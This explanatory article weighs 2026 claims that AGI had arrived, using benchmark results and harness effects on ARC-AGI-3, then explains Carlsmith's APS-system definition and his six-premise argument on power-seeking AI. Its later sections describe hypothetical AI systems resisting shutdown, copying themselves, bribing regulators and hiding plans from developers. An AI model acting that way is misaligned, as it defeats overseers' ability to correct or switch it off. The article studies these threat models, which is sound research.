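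That is a more than sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, and if it continues, the score will soon pass 50%. But in November 2026 the best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects. The index is also easier to meet than the charter's definition, because it covers only work that people can do remotely and an agent only has to equal the professional, not outperform them.

The research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Graders scored the work by hand against that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data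 centre.

An average of about 82% with no passes is possible because a report can be mostly right and still need an employee to redo the part that matters. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That looks like a failure of metacognition, one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found few good tests.

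Epoch is a single employer with unusual work and may have demanding standards, so its result is weak evidence about other work, such as routine bookkeeping. But it shows how uneven the best systems are. In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He stressed Astra's skill at using a computer for tasks such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. A few days later, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived.

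Of the two statements, Huang's is more definite and easier to check. 吴 argues that someone who calls a particular model AGI can be asked for a definition and the test results, whereas an "AGI era" is open to almost any interpretation. But Huang had already said in March 2026, before Astra's release, that AGI had been achieved. He also has a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells the chips that trained Astra, and he mentioned them in the same post. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term.

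Since neither man named a test, the AGI Society, which publishes the field's journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. Astra's results on recent benchmarks, as reported by OpenAI, varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
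| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a command-line terminal | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

The low score for office processes matters most for OpenAI's own definition of AGI. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026).

Some older tests provide little evidence about Astra. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a robot, since the task is to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

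Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form computers can check, and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Astra's use in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task, and its record on unfamiliar games is relevant to the video game task, but two strong results are well short of eight. The tasks also require more than human breadth, since hardly anyone could write a prize-winning book.

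Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales proposed a much simpler test. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By that account, Astra matched an expert at the work he gave it, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI if it held across enough kinds of work.

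*Fortune* also compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed, as TNW reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. One evaluation specialist told *Fortune* that late changes to settings and grading are normal before a launch, and some of the revisions favoured Anthropic's models. Even so, these changes support the demand by Burnell and colleagues for independent checks.

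### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. On each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The agent has to work out what the shapes are, what the moves do and how to win.

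The score depends on how many moves the agent needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of moves among those who finished it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more than the median number of moves. An average person would score lower, because the medians exclude people who gave up, and about half of those who finished a level needed more moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

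Astra's two scores come from the same network with different software around it. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapter uses OpenAI's own settings, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history instead of cutting off the beginning.

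OpenAI had studied the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With the two settings turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

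For Astra, the effect was larger still. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with reasoning turned off than at maximum effort in the standard harness. A model that isn't reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so how the adapter handled the history presumably accounts for much of the gain. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

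Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on ARC Prize's private games. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

Each harness has reasonable arguments for it. A common interface lets people compare companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But that interface erases a model's reasoning between moves, which no test does to people, and most customers don't use models that way. The adapter's settings are documented features that any developer can turn on.

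A harness can also contain its makers' ideas about how to solve the test. Zeng and colleagues built one that directs a model to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33%, with no change to the network. The engineers had supplied a method of discovery that suits these games very well, and Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should take this kind of built-in knowledge into account.

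This suggests counting memory as part of the system under test if it helps with every task, like the memory OpenAI's adapter provides, just as a person's memory is part of the person. When engineers design software for one benchmark, they deserve some of the credit for the score. By that standard, 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra as a system, as long as nobody presents it as the score of the network alone or compares it with scores from the standard harness.

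With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record a planned series of changes to coloured parts of a machine.

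### Scores since September

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table below compares them with the same models' highest scores, from ARC Prize's *Results*. The list of highest scores doesn't name the harness, but the figures for the two OpenAI models and for Gemini match their adapter results.

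| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by about 11 points in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. The scores in the right-hand column are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models.

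ARC Prize does not treat such scores as proof of AGI. It said so when it launched the benchmark, and after testing Astra it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most jobs and friendships, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Walsh adds that the games measure the ability to handle new problems and adapt efficiently, which is only part of human intelligence.

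The benchmark also doesn't measure how much text and practice went into training a model beforehand. It counts moves, which shows only how much experience an agent needs within a game, while ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks prior training matters, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn and reason much better.

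ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Critics could fairly object that a test-maker who writes a harder test after every success will never have to admit that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize answers that its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so they have to change as the gap does. That reasoning works as long as ordinary people find the new tasks easy. But most people find it hard to invent something new, so a system could fail such a test and still have human-level intelligence.

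### Which definitions the best systems meet

Whether AGI had arrived by December 2026 depends on which of these standards one adopts.

| Standard | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wide breadth at any level of skill | Language models since 2023 | Met |
| Human efficiency at unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games | 100% at best; 81.2% in the standard harness | Met by whole systems, but not under the common interface |
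| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57% | Missed by GPT-5; the 2025 paper predates Astra |
| Above the human median in all ten DeepMind faculties | No real system in the paper, and too few good tests | Untested |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index; no passes at Epoch | Missed on the work tested so far; physical work not covered |
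| Eight of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks | Strong results related to two of them | Not shown |

The third row is probably the most out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 depended on that ability. A newer system would very likely score well above 57%. But without long-term memory storage, it couldn't score above 90% however well it did on everything else, and keeping notes during a game falls far short of remembering a colleague's preferences for a year.

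Brockman's claim looks weakest by the standard in his own company's charter, since about four in five of Astra's freelance projects fell short of the professional's work. His claim is easier to defend if AGI means a system that can take on an unfamiliar problem of almost any kind and often solve it, which Astra does far better than the models of 2023. But that definition is about breadth and learning, and meeting it would not show that a company could hand over most of its work to the system.

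## What makes a system an APS system?

Under Carlsmith's definition, an APS system must be good enough at something that brings power, make plans, and base those plans on an accurate picture of what more power would let it do. The definition doesn't require a wide range of abilities, so a system could fail every test of AGI described so far and still be an APS system. It also leaves open whether the system seeks power.

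### Advanced capability

To have advanced capabilities, a system must outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, politics or war.

"Some set" means a system can qualify without covering the whole list, so the condition requires neither AGI nor superintelligence. Carlsmith doesn't say how small the set can be. A program that only wrote fraudulent emails would practise a kind of persuasion, but it would probably bring its operator some money and not much power.

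An APS system must be more skilled than many definitions of AGI require. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult, whereas an APS system has to outperform the best people in the field. It also has to do nearly all of the work by itself. If a program doubled the speed of an excellent hacker, the two together might outperform everyone else, but the program alone wouldn't qualify.

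It isn't always clear who "the best humans" are. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed a draft of the report in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He points out that individuals don't perform most of the tasks on the list. Developing the International Space Station, for example, has taken thousands of people with different skills, along with many pieces of software. Carlsmith agreed in a reply on the form. Automating nearly all of a task like this means replacing an organisation, which is much harder than outperforming its best engineer.

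The tasks that bring power change over time, so "today's world" needs a date as well. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he meant the world of 2021. Suppose that by 2040 superhuman AI guards every bank. A system that could have robbed any bank in 2021 might be unable to rob one then, but it would still have advanced capabilities in his sense. Without a fixed date, a system would drop out of the category only because defences had improved.

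Carlsmith set the capability condition low on purpose. He says he is erring towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He hasn't heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. If he had to be more precise, he would choose the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He doesn't require this much, because the threats that concern him could arise earlier.

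### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. According to Carlsmith, such a system has a model that links possible actions to their outcomes, and it selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

One of his examples is a person working out the safest way to cut down a tree. They might predict that one cut would drop the tree on the house and another would drop it in the field, and choose the second because they prefer that outcome. If the tree hits the house anyway, we can ask whether their model of the world was wrong and they misjudged the fall, or whether they had a surprising objective and wanted to hit the house. People often use this distinction to explain one another's behaviour.

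Some computer programs follow the two parts literally, either by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring the results or by working backwards from the desired end. People may not think in such an orderly way, and some researchers dispute whether human thinking works like this at all. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that a system do something close enough for us to predict its behaviour on this basis. If a friend has a flight on Friday morning, we can predict that they will pack by Thursday night, whatever is going on in their brain. The Alignment Newsletter calls this definition very broad and notes that it doesn't require a literal planning algorithm.

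Not everything people do involves planning. Pulling your hand away from a hot stove, for example, is a reflex that doesn't depend on any prediction. But the boundary between reflexes and planning is blurry, because all complex thinking consists of many simple steps. Finding simple rules inside a system therefore doesn't show that the system as a whole isn't planning. Carlsmith thinks resemblance to human planning comes in degrees, and that it's unclear how much planning goes into many animal behaviours.

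He prefers "planning" to "trying" because people use "trying" loosely. We might say that a microwave is trying to warm our food, but few of us would say that it is planning to. He wants to pick out the sort of thinking that could lead a system to discover that power is useful. A system that predicts the results of its actions might notice that more money would help it reach its goal, which a microwave can't do. Even so, he names confusion about these concepts as one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

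### What planning doesn't require

The phrase "pursuing objectives" may suggest a machine with one permanent goal that it never stops chasing. Carlsmith's definition is much less demanding. A system can be an agentic planner even if:

- it contains no explicit objective function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes;
- it isn't helpful to think of it as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result after weighting each possible result by its probability;
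- its goals are complicated or short-term, or vary with the circumstances;
- it plans only some of the time, or only when someone has given it a task;
- it plans a single action instead of a long series;
- it can't modify itself or learn anything after training;
- it can only answer questions;
- its plans concern its own work, such as which line of reasoning to follow next, and not the outside world;
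- it is made of many interacting parts, none of which plans on its own;
- nobody can easily tell whether it is planning.

Several of these points respond to Drexler's proposal for AI services, because a service can also be an agentic planner under Carlsmith's definition. A program that plans one delivery route when asked, and has no goals before or afterwards, could still qualify as one.

The planning condition is hard to test because it depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Two systems can behave the same way for different reasons, so an examiner who sees only their output may not be able to tell which one plans.

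### Strategic awareness

A definition this broad includes many harmless programs, and strategic awareness excludes most of them. An agentic planner is strategically aware if its models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping various kinds of power over people and the real world. Carlsmith suggests two questions that such a system's models would allow it to answer about as well as a human could:

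- "What would happen if I had access to more computing power?"
- "What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off?"

To answer the question about computing power, a system needs some idea of what limits its work now and what it could do with more. The question about being turned off is harder, because the system has to understand that people control it, that it can't finish its task after they switch it off, and that they may react badly if it interferes.

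The system must use the same models to make its plans, not just to answer the questions correctly. A chatbot might explain very well what would happen if it resisted being switched off, without this knowledge affecting what it does. A system that couldn't hold a conversation might still qualify if its internal models contained the answers.

Strategic awareness concerns what a system knows, not what it wants. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sorts what an AI would need in order to rationally seek a takeover into three groups: its capacity to plan in pursuit of goals, the content of those goals, and its incentives, such as its chance of success. Agentic planning and strategic awareness belong to the first group, so a system could have both and still see no reason to take over.

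Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees but doesn't say how much is enough. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his collection of responses to the draft, the forecaster Eli Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and the philosopher David Thorstad wanted to know how wide its scope has to be.

A trading program that understands financial markets very well but knows nothing about armies, elections or power stations would be a borderline case. It could predict that more capital would let it earn more and that regulators might suspend it, so it could answer a version of both of Carlsmith's questions within its own field. But it would not understand most forms of power, and the 2021 definition refers to "different forms of power" without saying how many.

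In later writing, Carlsmith asks whether an AI's models are sophisticated enough for it to recognise routes to problematic kinds of power when it searches for a plan. By that standard, the trading program would count if it could recognise that bribing a regulator would keep it running and let it act freely. This standard is better because it specifies what the required knowledge is for, but it also makes the classification depend on which routes to power are open to a particular system.

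Garfinkel is sceptical about much of Carlsmith's argument, but he thinks it would probably be very difficult to keep the dangerous part of this knowledge out of a useful planning system. He gives the example of an autonomous weapon, which has to predict that certain actions will kill people and that dead people can no longer act in order to do its job. It would be hard to teach it this while keeping it from working out that its overseer, if dead, couldn't switch it off.

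### How Carlsmith sorts his examples

Carlsmith applies the planning and awareness conditions to real and imagined systems. In the table, "open" means he left the question undecided. He does not explicitly say whether MuZero or AlphaStar has strategic awareness, so those entries follow his reasoning about AlphaGo.

| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | It reacts to the temperature without using a model of what its actions will cause |
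| AlphaGo | Yes | No | It plans its moves, but its model covers only the Go board |
| MuZero | Yes | No | It learns a model of a game and plans with it, but the model covers nothing else |
| Self-driving car | Yes, in some designs | Probably not | It plans routes and predicts traffic, but its models are too limited to answer the two questions |
| AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft | Open | No | It follows long, flexible strategies, but may not represent their long-term consequences |
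| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | Open | Open | It might plan as it writes, but its text alone can't show this; any knowledge of power would have to feed into its plans |
| Model that merely writes a business plan | No | No | It doesn't choose its words in order to promote an objective of its own |
| Interacting modules that do a CEO's job | Yes | Yes | Together they predict outcomes, select plans and carry them out |

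A system can reliably produce an outcome without agentic planning, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at a steady temperature in all weather. A forest fire is a stronger example because it spreads across varied ground and around obstacles, and would meet some proposed definitions of agency. Carlsmith excludes it because a fire doesn't use a model of the world to choose what to burn.

He gives a tentative verdict on self-driving cars, which he says he hasn't investigated. As he understands it, they combine route planning like that in a map application with short-term predictions of what other road users will do. Neither would enable a car to work out what it could accomplish with more computing power.

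AlphaStar and GPT-3 illustrate why success at a task that humans plan for is only weak evidence that a machine plans. A person needs to plan ahead to win at StarCraft or write complex software, but a machine might not. According to Carlsmith, people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need a certain human ability to do a certain task.

None of the real systems in the table was an APS system. The modules that do a CEO's job would be one if they also outperformed the best human strategists.

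### A planner made of parts that don't plan

In the CEO example, a company wants to automate its long-term strategy and builds four separate modules:

1. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
2. Another generates plans that the first module predicts will lead to high earnings.
3. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical.
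4. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks and assigns them to other systems.

Suppose the generator proposes buying a rival and raising prices. The earnings module predicts a large profit, but the ethics module predicts that the judges would object. The generator then proposes opening a factory abroad, which both modules rate highly, and the fourth module divides the work into steps such as finding a site and hiring staff. The combined system is aiming to raise earnings in a way that the judges would accept, even though no single module is. Carlsmith adds that this is no accident, because the company designed the arrangement to plan.

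A person could replace any of the modules, and a human ethics panel might be a valuable check. But a panel that approved everything would not change how the system behaved. Carlsmith also expects firms to face pressure to remove people from these systems as the machines get faster, because waiting for human decisions would slow everything down.

Garfinkel suggested this sort of example to Carlsmith but isn't sure that modular systems belong in the same category as a single network. In the Open Philanthropy review, he proposes a definition of APS systems that would exclude a loose network of thousands of models. Such a network might resemble an institution more than a mind, so studies of how organisations go wrong could be more useful than analogies with human psychology. The danger might come from how people connected the models rather than how they trained each one. People could also supervise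 the connections, which makes Garfinkel more optimistic about systems of this kind.

Carlsmith accepted much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who tried to predict its behaviour by treating it as one very large human would often be wrong. He still didn't want to exclude modular systems, because he worried that people would then dismiss the whole problem by saying that AI will be modular. He also doubted that modularity matters unless it makes a system easier to understand or control. A single trained network may have specialised parts, but that would help little if nobody could tell what they were doing. If engineers can't write the basic abilities by hand, much of the important thinking will take place inside the modules, where it is hard to see.

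### Does planning require time to think?

Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed most persistently about what planning is. Garfinkel bases his view loosely on a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. A system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The system can improve its policy by acting in the real world and seeing what works, which is learning, or by simulating what would happen if it acted differently. Garfinkel calls the second method planning when the simulation takes place inside the system.

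AlphaGo can choose moves with or without search. Its trained network processes the board position and suggests promising moves. Monte Carlo tree search then explores many possible continuations of the game and uses the results to choose a move. Given more time, the search can consider more continuations, and AlphaGo's choice tends to improve. Extra time makes no difference when the search is turned off, because the network processes the board only once before giving its answer.

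Garfinkel thinks the Go-playing system plans only when it uses tree search. In his view, a planner must be able to get better at some task without new experience of the real world. For example, if he had to run several errands immediately, he might take an inefficient route, but with a few minutes to think he would probably find a shorter one. A network without search can't improve in this way. With enough training it might play Go as well as any human, but he thinks it would choose its moves differently.

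In Open Philanthropy's form, Carlsmith also replies that planning determines a decision in a particular case and needn't change the system's general rule for making decisions. A network whose weights never change could run simulations internally as it processed its input, then choose an action based on the results. Carlsmith would call that planning, even if the network would go through the same process the next time.

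After Carlsmith published the reviews, another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested that if developers made AlphaGo's network larger and trained it for longer, it would eventually simulate possible moves without a separate search procedure, because that would be the simplest way to play well. Garfinkel accepted that this was conceivable on a loose definition of planning. But an input passes through each layer of the network only once, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of reasoning the network can perform. Garfinkel thought eight layers would be far too few. Kokotajlo agreed, and estimated that the human brain takes something like 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, a minute's thought about a chess move would involve about 6,000 steps.

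Carlsmith then proposed a test to separate the two views. A system receives a problem, runs its simulations and answers, and then receives the same problem again. On the view he attributed to Garfinkel, a planner should be able to do better on the second attempt because of the thinking it did on the first. Carlsmith did not think a system needed this ability to count as a planner.

However, the test doesn't quite capture what Garfinkel had said. If AlphaGo deleted its simulations after every move, it would have to repeat them when it saw the same position again, and it would do no better. But it would still choose better moves when it had longer to think, which was Garfinkel's reason for calling it a planner. The discussion therefore contains three possible requirements:

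| System | Simulation influences the decision | More thinking time improves the decision | A second attempt goes better because of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's network without tree search | Possible in principle if the network is deep enough | No | No |
| AlphaGo with tree search, but no record of past simulations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who planned the same errands yesterday | Yes | Yes | Yes |

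Carlsmith requires only the first of these properties, which makes his definition the hardest to test because an examiner would need to know what happens inside the network. Garfinkel's requirement is much easier to check from outside. He wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better with more time to think. Language models that reason at length before answering have since provided such evidence.

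### Why the meaning of planning affects the risk

Garfinkel also questioned why planning should be a condition at all. In principle, a system with enough experience could learn any behaviour that another system might reach by planning. A chess program will learn, without planning, that its queen is worth protecting once it has lost enough games. In the same way, a system might learn to seek power because doing so had worked before.

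His best answer is that planning could hide the process. He imagines a Bond villain who can't plan and has to learn to take over the world by trial and error. Someone would almost certainly stop the villain after one of the early failures. A villain who could rehearse everything mentally might show no sign of the scheme until it was ready. Developers might likewise miss an AI's scheme if its simulations were too obscure for them to read.

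Carlsmith argues that a system that plans with strategic awareness can infer that power would help it and act on this, even if it has never been rewarded for seeking power. He also thinks some tasks can't be learned by repetition. His example is arriving on a new planet and working out, by a deadline, how to build a car from the unfamiliar materials there. A system probably couldn't do this without predicting the results of its actions.

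He agrees that planning is more dangerous when it also changes a system's later behaviour, because the system may then develop in unexpected ways without any new data. But he doesn't think the danger depends on such changes. A newly trained model might run better simulations than any earlier one and discover during its first task that gaining power would be useful.

Garfinkel opened the discussion under the published reviews by remarking that he and Carlsmith still didn't understand each other's views on planning. Carlsmith said that the comments there gave him a clearer idea of Garfinkel's view. Thorstad had also asked for a clearer account of agentic planning. Carlsmith has since distinguished being able to plan from having one's behaviour driven by planning, and notes that a language model might do the first without the second. He also asks whether a system is coherent enough to carry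 out its chosen plan, since a system that kept abandoning its plans for other priorities would be less of a threat.

### A simpler definition, and the couch potato

According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, an academic computer scientist who reviewed the draft anonymously was hesitant about the definition of APS systems. Garfinkel thought the concept was a large improvement on "AGI" and "transformative AI", but he found its three conditions inelegant because each needed so much explanation. He suggested replacing them with the single condition that a system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users.

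This has the advantage of describing the problem that developers would face, which is to build a system that can work out how to seize power but chooses not to. Carlsmith liked that way of putting it, but he had two objections to the definition:

- It would leave out a system that would have been powerful in 2021 but can't gain much power in a world with better defences.
- It would include a system that only produces plans when asked. Such a system might correctly predict that a certain action would give it control of its users, without using predictions like this to pursue any objective.

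Garfinkel's other concern was that the word "objectives" brings to mind a single-minded, restless agent. His counterexample is a couch potato who spends most of their time at home playing video games. This person plans when they consider going to the gym and decide to stay in, and they understand what money and influence could do for them. They therefore meet the conditions for agentic planning and strategic awareness, but nobody worries that they will take over the world.

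Garfinkel would rather talk about how a system behaves, and how learning and planning shape that behaviour, than describe it as a set of objectives. If we describe a couch potato as a set of objectives, Garfinkel argues, building an AI that behaves like one sounds almost impossible. It is like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and balancing them so that it barely moves, when one badly placed rocket would send it flying. But couch potatoes don't seem to depend on such a delicate balance, and a small change in what they want wouldn't normally turn them into tyrants.

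Carlsmith accepts that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner and that the example is worth keeping in mind. But he thinks couch potatoes have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding hassle. They will even seek power if it is easy enough to get, since most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. They also lack advanced capabilities. The difficult task is to build a system that is just as unthreatening but outperforms the best humans at science, hacking or military strategy, because such a system might gain power with very little effort.

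He also conceded, in Garfinkel's favour, that some people who are extremely good at science or engineering are passive in many other ways, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at their work without making them much more interested in power.

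## Why does the power-seeking argument use APS systems instead of AGI?

Carlsmith's argument is about AI that takes power from people and keeps it, so he defined APS systems by the properties that the later steps of the argument rely on. AGI is defined by breadth of ability, which plays no direct part in the argument. An argument about AGI would include broadly capable systems with no objectives of their own, even though its later steps wouldn't apply to them, and would leave out narrower systems that excelled at hacking or military strategy.

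### What each condition contributes

Money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective, but their usefulness affects what a system does only if the system can plan and has strategic awareness. The definition of APS systems therefore includes both conditions. A program that classifies proteins, however accurate, doesn't choose its outputs for their consequences. AlphaGo does plan, but its plans never extend beyond the Go board. A system that meets both conditions can work out that more computing power would help it finish a task, and can act on that conclusion.

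Advanced capability determines whether a system's attempts to gain power are worth worrying about. If a weak system tried to copy itself to another computer, it would probably fail and its owner would delete it. Carlsmith wanted to pick out systems whose combined attempts to gain power could plausibly end with nearly all of humanity losing control.

### Accidents and adversaries

A power-seeking system would predict people's attempts to contain it and work against them. Plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't adapt to the clean-up effort. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they spread, but they can't reason about the people trying to contain them.

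Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs the electricity grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends power only to town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm in town B, but engineers could switch the system off and fix it. If the AI broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the engineers from removing it, they would have to deal with a system working against them as well as the original flaw.

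Carlsmith calls behaviour *misaligned* when it results from the system's objectives and the designers didn't intend it. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company. Most misaligned behaviour doesn't threaten humanity's future, and he thinks people would usually notice and correct it. He expects correction to be much harder when the system is trying to prevent it.

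*Transformative AI* (TAI), a category that many forecasters use, would not have suited Carlsmith's purpose either. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The disempowerment of all humans would be a transition of that size, so Carlsmith says that this kind of transformation is "the result, not the cause" of what he wants to forecast. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a virus will cause a pandemic needs to start with how it spreads, because calling it a "pandemic virus" would assume the answer.

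### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. In 2021 he gave each one a credence (a subjective probability), assuming the earlier premises were true. Multiplying these credences gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
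| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
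| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. Carlsmith was unsure about the third because developers might remove most of the problem by training systems hard against any power-seeking they can observe. He also expected testing to expose many faulty systems before release. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. A disaster of that size might make governments and companies act, though he thought things would look dire by then.

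Carlsmith warned readers not to take the result too seriously. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A long chain of premises can also bias the answer downwards, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. As a check, he restated the argument with only three premises, and 65% × 35% × 20% again came to about 5%. This is only weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

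In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the individual premises, so it doesn't show which of them he now considered more likely.

The argument has changed little since 2021. Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* became a chapter of the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the argument's six premises from this chapter, and they match the 2021 premises, including the 2070 deadline. Thorstad, one of the argument's main critics, co-edited the collection. In November 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

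### What a low threshold does to the numbers

Carlsmith set his capability condition low on purpose. It is closer to a necessary threshold for danger, where no system below it is dangerous, than to a sufficient one, where every system above it is dangerous.

Using APS systems means the argument leaves out few dangerous systems. If Carlsmith had started with machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people, a takeover by a less capable system wouldn't count, and the total would understate the risk. He still describes his estimate as a lower bound, partly because a system that doesn't qualify as APS might also seek power.

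The disadvantage is that the later credences have to allow for the weaker systems that the condition lets in. Imagine that someone reads "some set of tasks" more loosely than Carlsmith did, and therefore raises the first credence from 65% to 90%. If they leave the other five alone, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.1%, although only a definition has changed. To keep the total the same, they could lower the fifth credence from 40% to about 29%:

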